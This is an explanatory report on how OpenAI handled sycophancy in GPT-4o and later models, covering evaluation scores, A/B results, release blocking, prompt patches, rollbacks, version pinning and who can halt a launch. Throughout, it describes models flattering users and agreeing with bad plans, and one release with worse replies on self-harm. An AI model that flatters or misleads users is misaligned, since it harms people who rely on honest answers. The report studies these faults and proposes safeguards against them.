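In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it said it would treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, announce small updates with their known limitations, and let volunteers try some models before release.

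The record since then is mixed but includes real changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The A/B results are better evidence because the offline test may closely resemble the training signal. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, and used them to compare that month's default model with the August version.

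A release in August 2026 tested the promise to block releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies on this subject in online experiments, and it released the model with continued monitoring. This looks like the 2025 mistake, except that the online check counted the harmful behaviour itself instead of whether users liked the model. However, such replies are rare, and OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it checked. If an online sample contains only a handful of conversations about self-harm, finding no increase is weak evidence.

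In the most recent case, which again involved sycophancy, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its replies to a set of health questions were 12% shorter, and its length-adjusted score on them fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Its score on a mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7, a drop that is probably not due to chance.

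OpenAI published these results in an addendum, so the promise to describe small updates has had some effect. But it showed the factual errors only in a chart without numbers, and it didn't publish a comparison showing how much flattery had fallen. A team that accepts more factual errors in exchange for less flattery should measure both changes.

### Prompt patches, rollbacks and pinned versions

Changing the system prompt is the fastest repair because it requires no training. OpenAI used it to reduce the harm within hours while it prepared the rollback, but says that prompts have a more limited effect than further training. An instruction such as "do not flatter the user" may cut obvious praise and still leave a model that agrees with bad plans. It can also make replies curt, so the team should run its regression suite on the patched model. Once the rollback is complete, the team has to remove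 the patch, which was written for a different model.

To roll back quickly, a team needs to have stored the old model's weights, system prompt, chat template and serving settings together, since nobody has tested the old model with a new prompt. The old version should also stay loaded on some servers until the rollout is over. It is easier to agree before release on the limits that trigger a rollback, such as complaints doubling or false refusals rising by 2 points compared with users still on the old model that week. The team should also keep votes and conversations from the faulty version out of the next training set, since they may train the fault back in.

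OpenAI expanded the release from a small A/B test to all its users in about a day. If it had paused at 5% of users for two days, the model would still have reached roughly 25 million weekly users, but the complaints would probably have arrived before the other 475 million had it.

An update that improves chat for most people can break software that business customers built around the old model's behavior. Version pinning lets a customer stay on a named version while others move to the new one. OpenAI did something similar in its own products in August 2026, when it moved the chat tab in ChatGPT to new versions of GPT-5.6 but kept its coding and work tools on the July versions.

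Pinning only postpones a change. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from these products on 23 December 2026, and that it generally retires models two generations back to free computing capacity. A customer who pins a version also misses repairs, so a sycophantic version stays sycophantic. Some people prefer to keep such a version. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) described users trying to preserve GPT-4o for themselves through OpenAI's developer interface. A sensible contract offers a pinned version with an end date, several weeks in which both versions run so that the customer can test the new one, and an exception that lets the provider replace the pinned version if it has a serious safety fault.

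### Who can block a release

In April 2025, the people who noticed the fault could object to the launch but not stop it. ChatGPT's product head was responsible for the update, and by then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of the product's success. This arrangement can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, because a manager responsible for growth will naturally find a growth figure more convincing than a colleague's unease.

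Meta requires a model to pass both automated safety evaluation and review by people who try to provoke failures before it goes into production. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had introduced an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that can block its strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, from internal use. Such checks work for faults that someone has defined, so they wouldn't have stopped HH, which failed no test.

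Someone has to be able to stop a release on judgement when a fault has no test. One workable rule is to let a named person who isn't responsible for the product's growth targets delay a release by a week. That person writes down what seems wrong, with examples, and the team spends the week building a test for it. If the test finds nothing, the release goes ahead. If the team wants to launch sooner, a senior manager has to sign a written reason. The time limit keeps one person's taste from blocking every update, and the written reason makes it harder to dismiss an objection just because the charts look good.

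In a small company, the right person is often whoever reads the customer complaints, because they know how the product fails, will deal with the consequences, and didn't train the model.
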